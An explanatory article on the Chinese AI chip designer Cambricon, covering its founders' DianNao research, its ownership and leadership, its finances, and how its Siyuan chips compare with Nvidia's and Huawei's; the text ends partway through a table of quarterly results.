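# Cambricon: its founders, its leadership and its standing as China's AI chip champion

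## The Chen brothers' research and the founding of Cambricon

Cambricon Technologies (寒武纪) is a Beijing company that designs AI chips for data centres, phones and other devices. The brothers Chen Tianshi and Chen Yunji founded it in 2016 out of the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its shares have traded on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, since July 2020. It now makes a profit, according to Cambricon's annual report summary for 2025 (2026).

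Cambricon's products are AI accelerators, chips built to do the arithmetic of neural networks faster or with less energy than a general-purpose processor can. That arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition. Each layer of a network multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights from data, and inference runs the finished model on new inputs. Chen Yunji has compared a general-purpose processor to a Swiss Army knife, which does more things, and an accelerator to a kitchen knife, which people use for cooking. The South China Morning Post's *The brothers behind Cambricon, the chip start-up powering China's AI ambitions* (2019) repeats the comparison from an earlier interview.

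Cambricon is also a fabless company, meaning that it designs chips and pays a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China, to make them. According to its *Prospectus for Initial Public Offering of Shares* (2020), Cambricon then bought its silicon wafers mainly from TSMC, and its design software and ready-made circuit blocks mainly from Cadence, Synopsys and ARM. None of these four suppliers is a mainland Chinese firm.

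### From the youth class to ICT

The brothers grew up in Jiangxi province, where their mother worked in education and their father was an electrical engineer. Chen Yunji, the elder by about two years, entered university at 14 and Chen Tianshi at 16, and both had doctorates in computer science by 24, according to a trade-press profile that the South China Morning Post cites. Caixin's *Cambricon Tops China's Market* (2025) reports that both went through the youth class of the University of Science and Technology of China, a programme for exceptionally young students. The brothers then joined ICT.

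The brothers arrived with different skills. Chen Yunji worked on processor design, and much of his early published work concerns how to check that a processor behaves as its designers intended. When several cores on one chip share a memory, for instance, the designers must verify that every core sees the others' reads and writes in a permitted order. According to Chen Tianshi's page at ICT, *Tianshi Chen*, a 2009 paper on this problem was the first from mainland China at HPCA, a leading conference on computer architecture. Chen Yunji was the first author and his brother was a co-author. Chen Tianshi had taken his first degree in mathematics, in 2005. His early papers are theoretical and analyse how long evolutionary algorithms take to find a good solution by varying and selecting candidates.

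By 2011 the brothers and their colleagues had brought the two lines of research together, using machine learning to help design processors, for example to predict where design bugs would turn up. The reverse idea, designing processors to run machine learning, had little support. Chen Tianshi told China Science Daily in 2019 that the choice was "out of the mainstream" when he made it about ten years earlier, and that AI was not yet a buzzword, let alone AI chips. A successful founder may overstate how isolated he was at the start, but the background fits his account. Neural networks had boomed in the 1980s and 1990s and then lost ground to other methods, so a chip that could run only neural networks looked like a bet on a technique that much of the field had dropped.

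It is unclear exactly when the research began. In their slides for a course on AI computing systems, Chen Yunji, Li Ling and Li Wei (2020) count ten years of persistence from 2007, but the earliest paper on neural-network hardware in Chen Tianshi's own list of selected publications dates from 2012. That paper, *BenchNN*, argued that there was demand for such hardware because about half the programs in a standard set of processor benchmarks could be rewritten as machine-learning tasks, so an accelerator for a few algorithms might serve many uses.

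### DianNao and the cost of moving numbers

DianNao was a joint project of ICT and Olivier Temam at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and ran from 2012 to 2014. The name is Chinese for "computer" and literally means "electric brain". The *DianNao* paper (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2014) criticized earlier designers for making the arithmetic fast but neglecting the traffic between the chip and its main memory.

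That traffic matters because, by their own figures, fetching a weight from main memory takes about 1,900 times as much energy as multiplying by it. In their model, reading 256 bits from main memory takes 17.6 nanojoules, or about 1.1 nanojoules for each of the sixteen 16-bit numbers retrieved. One of their 16-bit multipliers draws 577 microwatts, so it uses roughly 0.0006 nanojoules in a clock cycle of 1.02 nanoseconds.

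If a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and every input feeds every output, it has 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million, weights. At 16 bits each, they fill about 34 megabytes. A naive program computes one output at a time, reading all 4,096 inputs and another 4,096 weights for each. In total it reads 16.8 million weights and makes 16.8 million input reads, although there are only 4,096 different inputs.

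DianNao avoids most of the repeated reading with small memories on the chip, called buffers, placed right beside the multipliers. One buffer holds inputs (2 kilobytes), one holds outputs (2 kilobytes) and one holds weights (32 kilobytes). An ordinary processor would use a single cache for all three. The designers split the storage because the computing unit needs 32 bytes of inputs per cycle but 512 bytes of weights, and a memory with a single width would waste either energy or time. The program then cuts the layer into blocks that fit the buffers, a technique called tiling. For the example layer it runs like this:

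1. The chip loads the first 1,024 inputs, which fill the input buffer.
2. In each cycle the computing unit takes 16 of those inputs and 256 weights, forms 256 products and adds them to running totals for 16 outputs.
3. After 64 cycles it parks the 16 totals in the output buffer and starts on the next 16 outputs, with the same 1,024 inputs.
4. Once it has totals for 1,024 outputs, the output buffer is full. Only now does the chip load the next 1,024 inputs and add their contributions.

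Four such rounds finish a quarter of the outputs, and the chip repeats the procedure for the other three quarters. In total, it loads each input four times, for 16,384 loads instead of 16.8 million.

A layer of this kind uses each weight only once per input, so tiling can't reduce the weight traffic, and all 34 megabytes must still come from main memory. Tiling therefore removes about half the total traffic. The designers measured the same reduction for such layers, according to *Diannao Family*, a later overview of the project. At the simulated memory's 250 gigabytes a second, loading the weights would take about 134 microseconds, while the multipliers would need about 67 microseconds to use them. Many image-recognition layers have far fewer weights to load because they apply the same few across the whole picture.

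The other saving came from lower-precision arithmetic. Chen and colleagues used 16-bit fixed-point numbers instead of the 32-bit floating-point numbers that researchers commonly used. This cut the multiplier's area to about a sixth and its power to about a seventh, while the error rate on a standard test of recognizing handwritten digits rose only from 3.1% to 3.4%.

The finished design occupied 3.02 square millimetres in a 65-nanometre process and drew 485 milliwatts, not counting main memory. It performed 452 billion operations a second. (The paper also gives 496 operations every 1.02 nanoseconds, which works out to 486 billion a second.) On ten large layers from networks of the time, it was on average 117.87 times faster than the baseline and used 21.08 times less energy, including main memory.

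However, the baseline was a modest one, a single simulated 2 GHz processor core with a 128-bit SIMD unit, which applies one instruction to eight 16-bit numbers at once. DianNao could perform 62 times as many arithmetic operations per cycle, which accounted for about half of the speed-up ratio. Much of the rest arose because the core averaged only 2 of a possible 8 operations per cycle. The core also lacked a prefetcher, the circuit that fetches data before the program needs it, and the designers expected that adding one would cancel DianNao's extra advantage on the layers where it did best. On one small layer, DianNao was barely twice as fast. The 2014 paper does not compare DianNao with a graphics processor, and its figures come from simulation and a finished layout, not from a manufactured chip.

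DianNao ran only inference. Chen and colleagues explained that researchers would like faster training but were "a small market" compared with the end users who needed to run finished networks. They planned to add training later, but they underestimated how much money would go into chips for it.

Three successors followed, and two of them addressed the weight problem directly. DaDianNao ("big computer") eliminated main memory. Its designers spread the weights over many chips, each with 32 megabytes of dense on-chip memory for them, and sent only the inputs and outputs between chips. The example layer would exactly fill one such chip, and only thousands of numbers would have to move, compared with 16.8 million for DianNao. In simulation, *Diannao Family* reports, one chip ran large layers 21 times faster than Nvidia's K20M graphics processor, using 1/330 of the energy. ShiDianNao, designed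 for cameras and other sensors, held a whole image-recognition network on the chip and was 60 times as energy-efficient as DianNao. PuDianNao instead supported seven machine-learning methods. This breadth limited its speed to 1.2 times that of the K20M, though it drew just 0.6 watts.

DianNao and DaDianNao each won the best-paper award at a major conference in 2014. By Chen Yunji and colleagues' count, nearly a quarter of the papers at ISCA, the leading computer architecture conference, cited the group's work between 2016 and 2018. The research that led to Cambricon was international and partly funded by American companies. The 2014 paper's acknowledgments list funding from Google, Intel and the French research agency, as well as China's national science foundation, its state 863 technology programme and the Academy of Sciences.

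### An instruction set and a company

These accelerators could run only the types of network layer they were designed for. An instruction set is the list of elementary commands that a processor accepts, and in these early designs each command corresponded to a whole layer. DianNao needed only three small programs to generate its code, one for each layer type it supported, and it could not run a new type that a researcher invented.

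*Cambricon* (2016), by Liu, Du and colleagues, broke the work into smaller pieces. Its instruction set has separate commands for single numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers), as well as for logic, moving data and controlling the order of steps. Programmers can combine these into layers that the chip's designers never thought of. The prototype handled all ten types of network in the group's test, while DaDianNao could handle only three, and the loss of speed and the increases in power use and chip area were negligible. The group chose the ten types itself, so the test is limited evidence of generality. Still, of the research described so far, this was what a chip company most needed, because customers write software for an instruction set, and that software goes on working if the next chip keeps the same commands.

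The company already existed when the paper appeared in June 2016. Chen Tianshi and Beijing Zhongke Suanyuan Asset Management, ICT's investment vehicle, had registered it on 15 March 2016 with capital of 900,000 yuan, according to Cambricon's *Notes to the Financial Statements* (2025). The other co-founders were Chen Yunji, Wang Zai and Liu Shaoli, the first author of the instruction-set paper. In that paper, Liu and Chen Tianshi list both ICT and Cambricon as their employers. Chen Yunji, who later went back to research, lists only Academy institutes.

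The brothers started Cambricon in March 2016, the same month that DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo used far more computing power than any phone could hold, and the brothers proposed to put that sort of ability into a phone. They named the firm after the Cambrian period, when the variety of animal life increased rapidly. Stephen Chen, in *AlphaGo on a smartphone?*, quotes Chen Yunji's hope that the first funding round might give the start-up the highest valuation of any Chinese company. At the time, the phone maker Xiaomi held the record among start-ups, at US$45 billion.

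The round closed in August 2016 at 50 million yuan. The prospectus lists 30 million from Paleozoic Ventures, a Suzhou fund, and 10 million each from iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, and Jinye, a Shanghai fund. The three received a little over a tenth of the company, valuing it at about 480 million yuan, or some US$70 million. EE Times China's *Ten fabless semiconductor start-ups most worth watching* names the investors as Oriza Seed, iFlytek and Yonghua, presumably because Oriza and Yonghua managed the two funds. The Academy gave US$1.4 million in April 2017, and in August a subsidiary of the State Development and Investment Corporation led a round of US$100 million, with Alibaba, Lenovo and the Academy's investment arm among the other investors, as Asian Scientist's *Cambricon Raises US$100 Million In Series A Funding* (2017) reported.

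Besides holding a stake in Cambricon, ICT gave the company a permanent and exclusive licence to the institute's patents on intelligent processors and helped write code for its programming language. At the end of 2019 some 27 people, about 4% of Cambricon's research staff, still held posts at the institute. In the prospectus the company maintained that the licensed patents were not part of its core technology. It had used only one group of them, in its first two processor designs for phones and its first data-centre chip. Those patents cover how a processor transfers data, which was also the subject of DianNao.

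Some observers see Cambricon as a technical achievement by researchers who understood earlier than most chip designers that neural networks would need their own hardware. Others see it as a beneficiary of protection, and Caixin has reported that US sanctions and Beijing's drive for self-reliance pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic chips. Still others, including the US officials who in December 2022 put Cambricon on the Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, see it as part of a state research system with links to the Chinese military.

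## Founder's company or state champion: who controls and runs Cambricon

Chen Tianshi controls more than twice as many votes at Cambricon as ICT, the state institute where the company began. On 30 September 2026 he held 28.32% of the shares in his own name, according to Cambricon's *2026 Third Quarter Report* (2026). The Aixi partnership, which he controls, held another 7.26%, bringing his total to 35.58%. ICT's investment vehicle, Zhongke Suanyuan, held 15.56%, and no other shareholder had more than 3.2%. Cambricon has no class of shares with extra votes.

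### Votes and board seats

Under Chinese company law, an ordinary shareholder resolution needs more than half of the votes at the meeting. A merger or a change to the articles of association needs two thirds, so Chen can block either on his own. Some 72,000 shareholders own the shares that neither Chen nor ICT controls. To outvote him on an ordinary resolution, ICT would need support from holders of about two fifths of those shares, or 20% of all shares.

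ICT's stake is large enough to win a board seat, however. Cambricon has rules for cumulative voting, in which each share carries one vote per open seat and a shareholder may give all those votes to one candidate. If shareholders fill the five ordinary seats this way, anyone with more than a sixth of the votes cast is sure to win one. ICT holds 15.56% of all shares, which is enough unless turnout exceeds 93%.

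Cambricon's annual report for 2025 lists nine directors. Four are Cambricon executives, including Chen, the chairman, and three are independent. One director, Liu Xinyu, is from the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT), and heads its technology development centre and runs Zhongke Suanyuan. The last, Jin Xiaoguang, comes from an investment company. The report names Chen as "actual controller", the Chinese legal term for whoever can direct a company's conduct.

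Chen has also kept his shares. His personal holding rose from 119.5 million shares at the end of 2024 to 178.1 million in September 2026. The increase exactly matches a bonus issue in May 2026 that gave shareholders 4.9 new shares for every ten they held. His percentage fell only because Cambricon issued shares to others. Zhongke Suanyuan did not sell either. Its stake was worth about 91 billion yuan on 23 October, based on the market value of 586.2 billion yuan reported in China Securities Journal's *Leading Domestic AI Chip Company* (2026).

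Cambricon is partly state-owned, but a private individual controls it. Some reference works call it a state-owned enterprise, probably because its filings class one of its shareholders, Zhongke Suanyuan, as a "state-owned legal person". The Hurun Research Institute, which ranks Chinese companies and fortunes, listed Cambricon among China's top ten private chip designers in 2020.

### The case for state influence

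Those who see Cambricon as an arm of the state can point to its funding, customers and people. Much of its early money came from the Academy and the State Development and Investment Corporation (SDIC), a central state investor. After losing its main customer, Huawei, Cambricon turned to government contracts and state-backed computing projects, a change Caixin considers crucial to the 2020 listing. On this view, the state kept Cambricon in business, and a company that depends on state orders has to build what the state wants, even if someone else controls the shareholder votes.

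Government grants also added 141 million yuan to Cambricon's results in 2023, equal to a fifth of its revenue. The company has two Communist Party branches with 101 full members, about 9% of the staff.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate party organisations, so Cambricon's party branches do not distinguish it from other private firms. Grants rose to 263 million yuan in 2025 but equalled only 4% of revenue. SDIC's venture capital arm had sold nearly all its stake by September 2023, the South China Morning Post reported at the time, and so missed most of the later rise in the share price. The sale is hard to reconcile with a plan to steer a national champion as a shareholder.

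New capital has come largely from ordinary investors too. In October 2025 Cambricon sold 3.99 billion yuan of new shares to 13 institutions, including the Swiss bank UBS. State-owned buyers took just under a tenth of the shares and foreign buyers about a sixth.

The argument about customers is harder to answer, because Cambricon withholds information that it believes could harm its business or related parties. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much of its revenue comes from state bodies.

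A dispute between Chen and ICT would show who really decides, but there is no public record of one. All the directors attended every board meeting they were due to attend in 2025, and Cambricon reports no objections from any of them. This is consistent with ICT being a passive investor, but also with Chen never having proposed anything that ICT disliked.

### The two brothers and the executive team

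Personal ties make a clash less likely, because Chen Yunji works for ICT, the institute that owns the second-largest stake. The Wire China's September 2025 profile, *Cambricon Technologies Corporation Limited*, describes him as still a professor there. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University's page *Prof. Yunji Chen* also lists him as director of the State Key Laboratory of Computer System and Architecture.

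The company's 2025 annual report does not list him among its directors, executives, core technical staff or ten largest shareholders. In August 2025, before the election, Caixin described him as the youngest candidate for membership of the Academy's information technology division. Chen Tianshi has been a guest researcher at ICT since October 2019.

Chen Tianshi is both chairman and general manager, the equivalent of chief executive. His senior colleagues are:

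- **Liu Shaoli**, a co-founder, helps lead the core technical staff as a deputy general manager. He took his doctorate at ICT under Chen Yunji.
- **Ye Haoyin** is chief financial officer and board secretary. She joined in 2019 from SDIC's venture capital arm, so she had worked for one of Cambricon's state investors.
- **Wang Zai**, another co-founder, is a deputy general manager and the staff's representative on the board. He had earlier worked on trading systems at a commodity exchange.
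- **Chen Shuai, Liu Yi and Zhang Yao** are deputy general managers on the technical side. Liu Yi spent four years at Nvidia in Shanghai before joining in 2016.

This team has been stable. All six have been with Cambricon since 2019 or earlier, and the current board's term runs to November 2028. Wang, Liu Shaoli and Ye were still directors when Chen chaired a board meeting on 28 July 2026, according to Cambricon's notice of its resolutions. There was one small change in February 2026, when Wang stopped managing Aijiaxi, a partnership that holds about 1% of Cambricon's shares.

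The same July meeting approved Cambricon's *2026 Restricted Share Incentive Plan* (2026), which offers 945 people, 85% of the staff, the right to buy shares at 750 yuan if they meet its conditions. Cambricon cancelled all the remaining awards from its 2020 and 2021 plans because staff had left or the company had missed its targets. Under the 2023 plan, 650 employees received 2.4 million shares in June 2025 at 75.10 yuan each, four months before institutions paid 1,195 yuan each for newly issued shares.

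The best-known person to leave Cambricon is Liang Jun, its former chief technology officer. On 1 November 2025 the company announced a lawsuit between the two, which its annual report describes as a labour dispute. Cambricon had reported no further developments by March 2026.

Liang may have had a lot of money at stake. The Wire China's ownership chart from September 2025 includes him among the five largest owners, with at least 2.7% of a company then worth US$87.5 billion. A direct holding of that size would have ranked fifth in Cambricon's own list of shareholders at the end of 2025, but he is not on it. Either he held the shares through another entity, he had sold them, or the chart was out of date.

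### Huawei and the turn to data centres

Cambricon began by licensing processor designs for customers to build into their own chips. Huawei used the designs in its premium phones and provided nearly all of Cambricon's revenue before 2019. The deal put the two-year-old company's product into mass use, and Cambricon's designs have since gone into more than 100 million phones and other devices. But the deal also left Cambricon dependent on a customer that had its own chip designers.

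Huawei then switched to designs from its subsidiary HiSilicon. In the first half of 2020, Huawei paid Cambricon 5.5 million yuan, less than a fifth of what it had paid a year earlier.

Accounts differ on why Huawei dropped Cambricon. Caixin blames US sanctions for forcing Huawei to develop its own chips, while others say Huawei made a commercial choice in 2018. The second explanation fits the dates better. Huawei presented its own AI chip architecture, Da Vinci, in October 2018, and the US did not put Huawei on the Entity List until May 2019. Losing access to American technology also gave Huawei no obvious reason to drop a Chinese supplier. The sanctions may have strengthened its wish to rely on its own designs, but they probably did not start the break.

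Cambricon's leaders had begun to prepare for a different business before the company lost Huawei as a customer. Its data-centre chip, the Siyuan 100, won a prize at a Shenzhen trade fair in November 2018, so the company already had a product to sell to the builders of computing centres. For customers with little technical expertise, it combined its own cards or servers with partners' equipment and added software to manage the whole cluster. This approach suited government projects, but they made Cambricon depend on public spending instead of Huawei.

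### The listing and the years of loss

Cambricon became a joint-stock company in November 2019 and listed on the STAR Market on 20 July 2020. Although its income from Huawei had just collapsed, the offering raised about US$369 million. On the first day, the shares rose 230% above the issue price, valuing the company at about US$12 billion.

The listing mattered most because it let Cambricon raise more money later. The company raised another 1.67 billion yuan from a share sale in 2023, while it was losing money, and the 3.99 billion in 2025. Its accumulated losses had reached 4.67 billion yuan by the end of 2024, and its research could hardly have continued without shareholders willing to cover them.

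The figures in Cambricon's annual report for 2025 show how steady the research spending was (in millions of yuan):

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 709 | 1,174 | 6,497 |
| Net profit or loss | −848 | −452 | 2,059 |
| Research spending | 1,118 | 1,072 | 1,169 |
| Government grants | 141 | 217 | 263 |

In 2023 Cambricon spent 1.58 yuan on research for every yuan of revenue. Cambricon's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) defended this by arguing that AI chips need heavy long-term investment and that only technical breakthroughs protect a company from competitors. Grants covered only between an eighth and a quarter of research spending in these years.

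The leaders did make cuts elsewhere. In July 2023 Cambricon laid off half the staff of its car-chip unit, Xingge (also written SingGo), to save money, the South China Morning Post reported. The unit was still a controlled subsidiary at the end of 2025. In the autumn of 2024 Cambricon moved 250 million yuan from a chip project, and about 320 million left over from the 2020 listing, into day-to-day funding.

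Cambricon needed the cash partly because it was buying ahead of demand. In 2024 it paid 3.09 billion yuan for goods and services, 2.6 times its revenue that year, and its inventory of chips and materials reached 1.77 billion yuan. Buying early was probably the company's boldest decision of its loss-making years. If the orders had not come, it would have had ageing parts and another year of losses, but revenue grew more than fivefold in 2025.

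These choices are fair evidence that Chen managed the company well. He let it depend on one customer for nearly all its business, but he had a second product ready when that customer left, and he protected the research budget when money was short. They are weaker evidence of his foresight, because the surge in demand also depended on government policy in Beijing and Washington.

### Chen Tianshi in public

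Chen's recent public remarks are cautious. At a results briefing on 26 October 2026, he said that large models were moving AI from "weak" systems that do specific tasks towards "strong" ones that handle complex general tasks. He expected this to keep raising demand for computing hardware. He argued that customers would need chips that make training and inference cheaper, and better software so that the chips work reliably with different programming frameworks. Ke Yang (2026) reported his answers in *Will Chip Shipments Exceed One Million Next Year?*

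These views closely match the strategy section of the 2025 annual report, so they probably reflect the company's agreed line more than Chen's private thinking. They do fit Cambricon's plan to spend about 2.05 billion yuan of the money it raised in 2025 on chips for large models and 1.45 billion on the software.

Chen was less forthcoming about the business. When investors asked about a rumour that Cambricon would ship more than a million chips in 2027, he said the company had never given that figure. He gave no sales numbers for the Siyuan 690 and no forecast for the fourth quarter, when Cambricon needed almost 4 billion yuan of revenue to reach its annual target of 13.5 billion.

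Several questions were about inventory, which had grown to 11.67 billion yuan, more than the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year. Chen said Cambricon bought according to customers' orders and its own forecasts, but he did not say how much of the inventory already had a buyer. He also said the company had written down 502 million yuan of inventory in those nine months, mainly because raw materials from earlier strategic stockpiling were getting old.

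## Can Cambricon replace Nvidia: chips, software, customers and profits

Some Chinese companies now use Cambricon's chips where they might once have used Nvidia's, but Nvidia remains by far the larger supplier. Cambricon sold 117,436 chips and cards in 2025, while Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards in China alone. Cambricon has almost no business outside China. According to its annual report, only 67,082 yuan of its 6.5 billion yuan in 2025 revenue came from abroad, which is little more than the average price of one card.

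### Market share against Nvidia and Huawei

About 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Liao's *Inside Cambricon's AI workload Test* (2026). Nvidia had roughly 55% of that market and Cambricon 2.9%. Huawei shipped about 812,000 cards, a fifth of the total, according to Peddie's *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* (2026). That is about seven times as many as Cambricon shipped.

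The gap with Huawei has probably narrowed. Smith (2025), in *'The Nvidia of China' says revenue spiked 14X last quarter*, puts the 2024 totals at 300,000 to 400,000 chips for Huawei and just over 10,000 for Cambricon. Cambricon's own growth rate implies that it sold about 39,000 that year, but that count includes small, cheap chips for use outside data centres.

Cambricon aimed to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, up to 300,000 of them Siyuan 590s and 690s, according to Bloomberg figures in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Its revenue target of 13.5 billion yuan for the year makes that look out of reach. In 2025 it earned an average of about 55,000 yuan per chip or card. At that price, 300,000 would bring in 16.5 billion yuan, while 13.5 billion equals sales of about 245,000. That number would be lower if many buyers chose the more expensive 690.

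Huawei is expanding too. Investors expect its monthly capacity for the newest Ascend chips to rise from tens of thousands to more than 100,000, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (1 December 2026). At that rate, Huawei would need about five weeks to make as many chips as Cambricon sold in 2025.

### The Siyuan 590 and 690

Sources disagree about when the 590 came out because they date different events. Pandaily's *Cambricon Unveils Three Autonomous Driving Chips Under Development* reports that Chen Tianshi presented it on 1 September 2022 as still in development. Slides from the online ZOMI Course list it as a 2023 product, and TrendForce's *Is Cambricon the Next NVIDIA or Unsustainable Growth Story?* gives the same year. Volume production reportedly began in the third quarter of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top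 AI Chip Startup* (2025). The launch date is therefore 2023, but the chip contributed little to Cambricon's revenue until late 2024.

The best-known claim about the 590, that it offers 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, is a press estimate. TrendForce took it from the magazine Business Today, while Liao gives 80% to 90% and credits "market commentary". The broker First Shanghai called the two chips close overall. Neither TrendForce nor Liao names the test behind the percentage, and the relative performance of two chips can vary greatly between tasks.

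TrendForce later estimated that the 590 is only 15% to 20% faster than the Siyuan 290, which Cambricon launched in 2021. If this and the earlier estimate are both right, the 290 already had more than two thirds of the A100's performance.

The figures for the 690 also come from market reports. The table compares them with Nvidia's published specifications and what is known of Huawei's chips. Arithmetic speed is in teraflops (trillions of operations a second) on 16-bit numbers. A dash means the source gives no figure.

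| Chip | Arithmetic (teraflops) | Memory (GB) | Links between chips (GB/s) | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 | 600 | Nvidia's specifications |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 900 | Nvidia's specifications |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | about 2,500 | about 190 | 1,800 | Nvidia's specifications |
| Siyuan 590 | under about 350 | under 98 | – | Inferred from the 690 |
| Siyuan 690 | over 700 | 196 | over 111 | Market reports |
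| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 400 | 64 | 64 | Research papers |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | about 130 | – | Analysts' estimate |

The Siyuan figures come from Liao, who reports that the 690 has more than twice the computing power and memory of the 590. For the 910B, the arithmetic figure comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the rest from *MindVL* (2025), a paper about training a model on Ascend chips. The 910C figures are the totals for a 384-chip system in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, divided by 384. CSET disputes that estimate and reports that Huawei cut the 910C's specifications to match the 910B's.

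Memory is the 690's strong point, if the reports are right. A model with 600 billion weights of one byte each fills 600 gigabytes. Holding it in memory would take eight H100s but only four 690s, not counting the working data for users' requests.

The 690's links to other chips may be a weakness, especially in training, when many chips must keep exchanging results. Liao gives their speed as over 890 gigabits a second, or about 111 gigabytes, an eighth of the H100's. But if the original source meant gigabytes, the 690 would nearly match the H100. Such a speed is possible for a Chinese chip, since the Zhenwu M890 from Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, reaches 800 gigabytes a second, according to Chen Yangyuan in *Alibaba's T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*.

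It is also unclear how many 690s customers have received. Liao puts large-scale production in early 2026, but TrendForce had warned that it might be delayed until the second half of the year.

The evidence for Huawei is better. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) measures the attention step in DeepSeek's models, in which the model relates each word to the others. When arithmetic was the bottleneck, a Huawei Ascend 910 die (a single piece of silicon) reached 65.4% of its peak speed, and Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for China, reached 66.7%. When memory was the bottleneck, the Huawei die reached 84.1% of its peak bandwidth and the H800 reached 89.6%. These results show that Huawei's software wastes little of its hardware's capacity, but they don't show that the two chips are equally fast, because each percentage is a share of that chip's own peak. Cambricon's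 annual report offers no such comparison, and its list of products doesn't name the 590 or the 690.

Critics can fairly call Cambricon's technology old. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. The commonly cited performance goal for Cambricon's 690 is 80% to 85% of an H100, and a Blackwell chip can do about three and a half times as much arithmetic per second as the 690 reportedly can.

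The objection matters less to a buyer who cannot count on getting Nvidia's newest chips. Liao reports that the 590 costs about a third as much as comparable Nvidia products. Even at 80% of their performance, it would provide 2.4 times as much computing per yuan, not counting electricity, servers and engineers' time. Buyers can realise this saving most easily in inference, because a company can often serve more users by adding machines that work separately.

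For training, a supplier can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Huawei's 384-chip system has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, by SemiAnalysis' estimate, though it uses five times as many chips. Cambricon is behind Huawei in connecting chips. Its annual report lists a switching chip, which would route data between accelerators, among the products it still plans to develop.

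### Moving a model from CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform, and developers wrote most AI software for it first. Cambricon's chips have their own instruction set, called MLU, so they cannot run CUDA programs directly.

How much work it takes to move a model from Nvidia's chips to Cambricon's depends on how its developers wrote it. Most use a framework such as PyTorch, which expresses a model as a series of operators, for example matrix multiplication. On an Nvidia machine, PyTorch runs each operator using Nvidia's libraries. Cambricon supplies substitutes for those libraries that work with PyTorch, TensorFlow and the Chinese framework Paddle. If the substitutes cover every operator in the model, the developers need to change little of their own code.

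Porting becomes difficult when developers have written operators directly in CUDA to make them faster. Engineers have to rewrite these in BANG, Cambricon's programming language, and compile them into MLU instructions. For example, DeepSeek has a fast version of its attention step for Nvidia's chips, called FlashMLA, but Huawei's chip needed a separate version for the test described above. The engineers must also replace Nvidia's library for sending data between chips, check that the model is still as accurate, and then find out which parts run slowly and why.

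A model can therefore run on a new chip long before a company would trust the chip to serve customers. Liao argues that long-term use depends on stability, debugging tools and engineering support as well as the range of operators. *MindVL* describes the same problem at Huawei, where simple adaptations of CUDA-based frameworks were expensive and lost performance. Cambricon has 887 research staff to do this work, but Huawei has far greater resources.

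Cambricon says in its annual report that it supported DeepSeek-V3.2 on the day of the model's release. Under inference, it lists that model along with Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-VL, Tencent's HunYuan, Meituan's LongCat and the GLM models, all of which it has adapted to its chips. Under training, it says it has trained several types of model and checked the results, but it names none of them. It also says it has worked with internet companies on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. So there is good evidence that current Chinese models run on Cambricon's chips, but little that anyone has trained a leading model on them from scratch.

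On 8 September 2026 Cambricon announced that it had joined the PyTorch Foundation as a platinum member, the highest tier, with a seat on the governing board, according to DIGITIMES's *Cambricon wins PyTorch Foundation board seat* (2026). The seat gives Cambricon a say in the foundation's budget and priorities, and regular contact with other companies that depend on PyTorch. The seat may also help it prepare for changes to PyTorch before they break its software. But PyTorch's maintainers, not the board, decide what goes into the code, and Cambricon must still write and test its own operators.

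Cambricon faces a more fundamental risk because its chips do only AI calculations, while graphics processors like Nvidia's can do many kinds. The Chen brothers bet on this specialized design at ICT, and it has worked while most large models have shared one basic design, the transformer. Liao points out that if developers moved to a very different design, Cambricon would have to redo much of its software. Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend carry a similar risk, but both companies have other businesses to support them.

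### Who buys the chips

Cambricon rarely names its customers. Its annual report refers to large deployments in telecoms, finance and the internet industry. Smith lists Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as customers, and Tom's Hardware reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounts for more than half of orders. Peddie cites a Caixin report that ByteDance ordered about 200,000 Siyuan 590s in advance. At the 2025 average price, that order would be worth 11 billion yuan, well over Cambricon's revenue for that year.

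The accounts do not show any customer that large. The biggest bought 1.70 billion yuan of products in 2025, or 26% of sales, and the next four accounted for 22%, 19%, 12% and 10%. ByteDance may have ordered chips that Cambricon had not yet delivered, or it may buy through several server makers. Cambricon combines customers in its accounts only if they have the same controlling owner, so independent server makers would be listed separately.

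Cambricon relied less on its largest customers in 2025 than in 2024, when a single customer provided 79% of revenue. But the five largest still accounted for 88.66% of sales in 2025, down from 94.63%. Four of the five were new that year, so it is not yet clear whether they will keep buying.

Cambricon has one advantage in selling to internet companies, which is that it does not compete with them. ByteDance may not want to depend on Alibaba's chips, or Alibaba on Baidu's, but any of them can buy from Cambricon. However, Cambricon has no parent company to guarantee it orders, and it could also lose customers to their own chips. Huawei, once its main customer, dropped it for in-house designs. Liao reports that ByteDance has more than 1,000 people working on its own chips and planned mass production in 2026.

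After new US restrictions limited their remote access to advanced chips, leading Chinese model developers indicated that they would adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster, according to a broker's report cited by Yicai. Yicai's article does not mention Cambricon among the beneficiaries.

### Profits, slower growth and inventory

After its first annual profit, 2.06 billion yuan in 2025, Cambricon made 3.72 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of 9.53 billion, according to Yicai's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom*. The quarterly results, in billions of yuan, were:

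| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Net profit |
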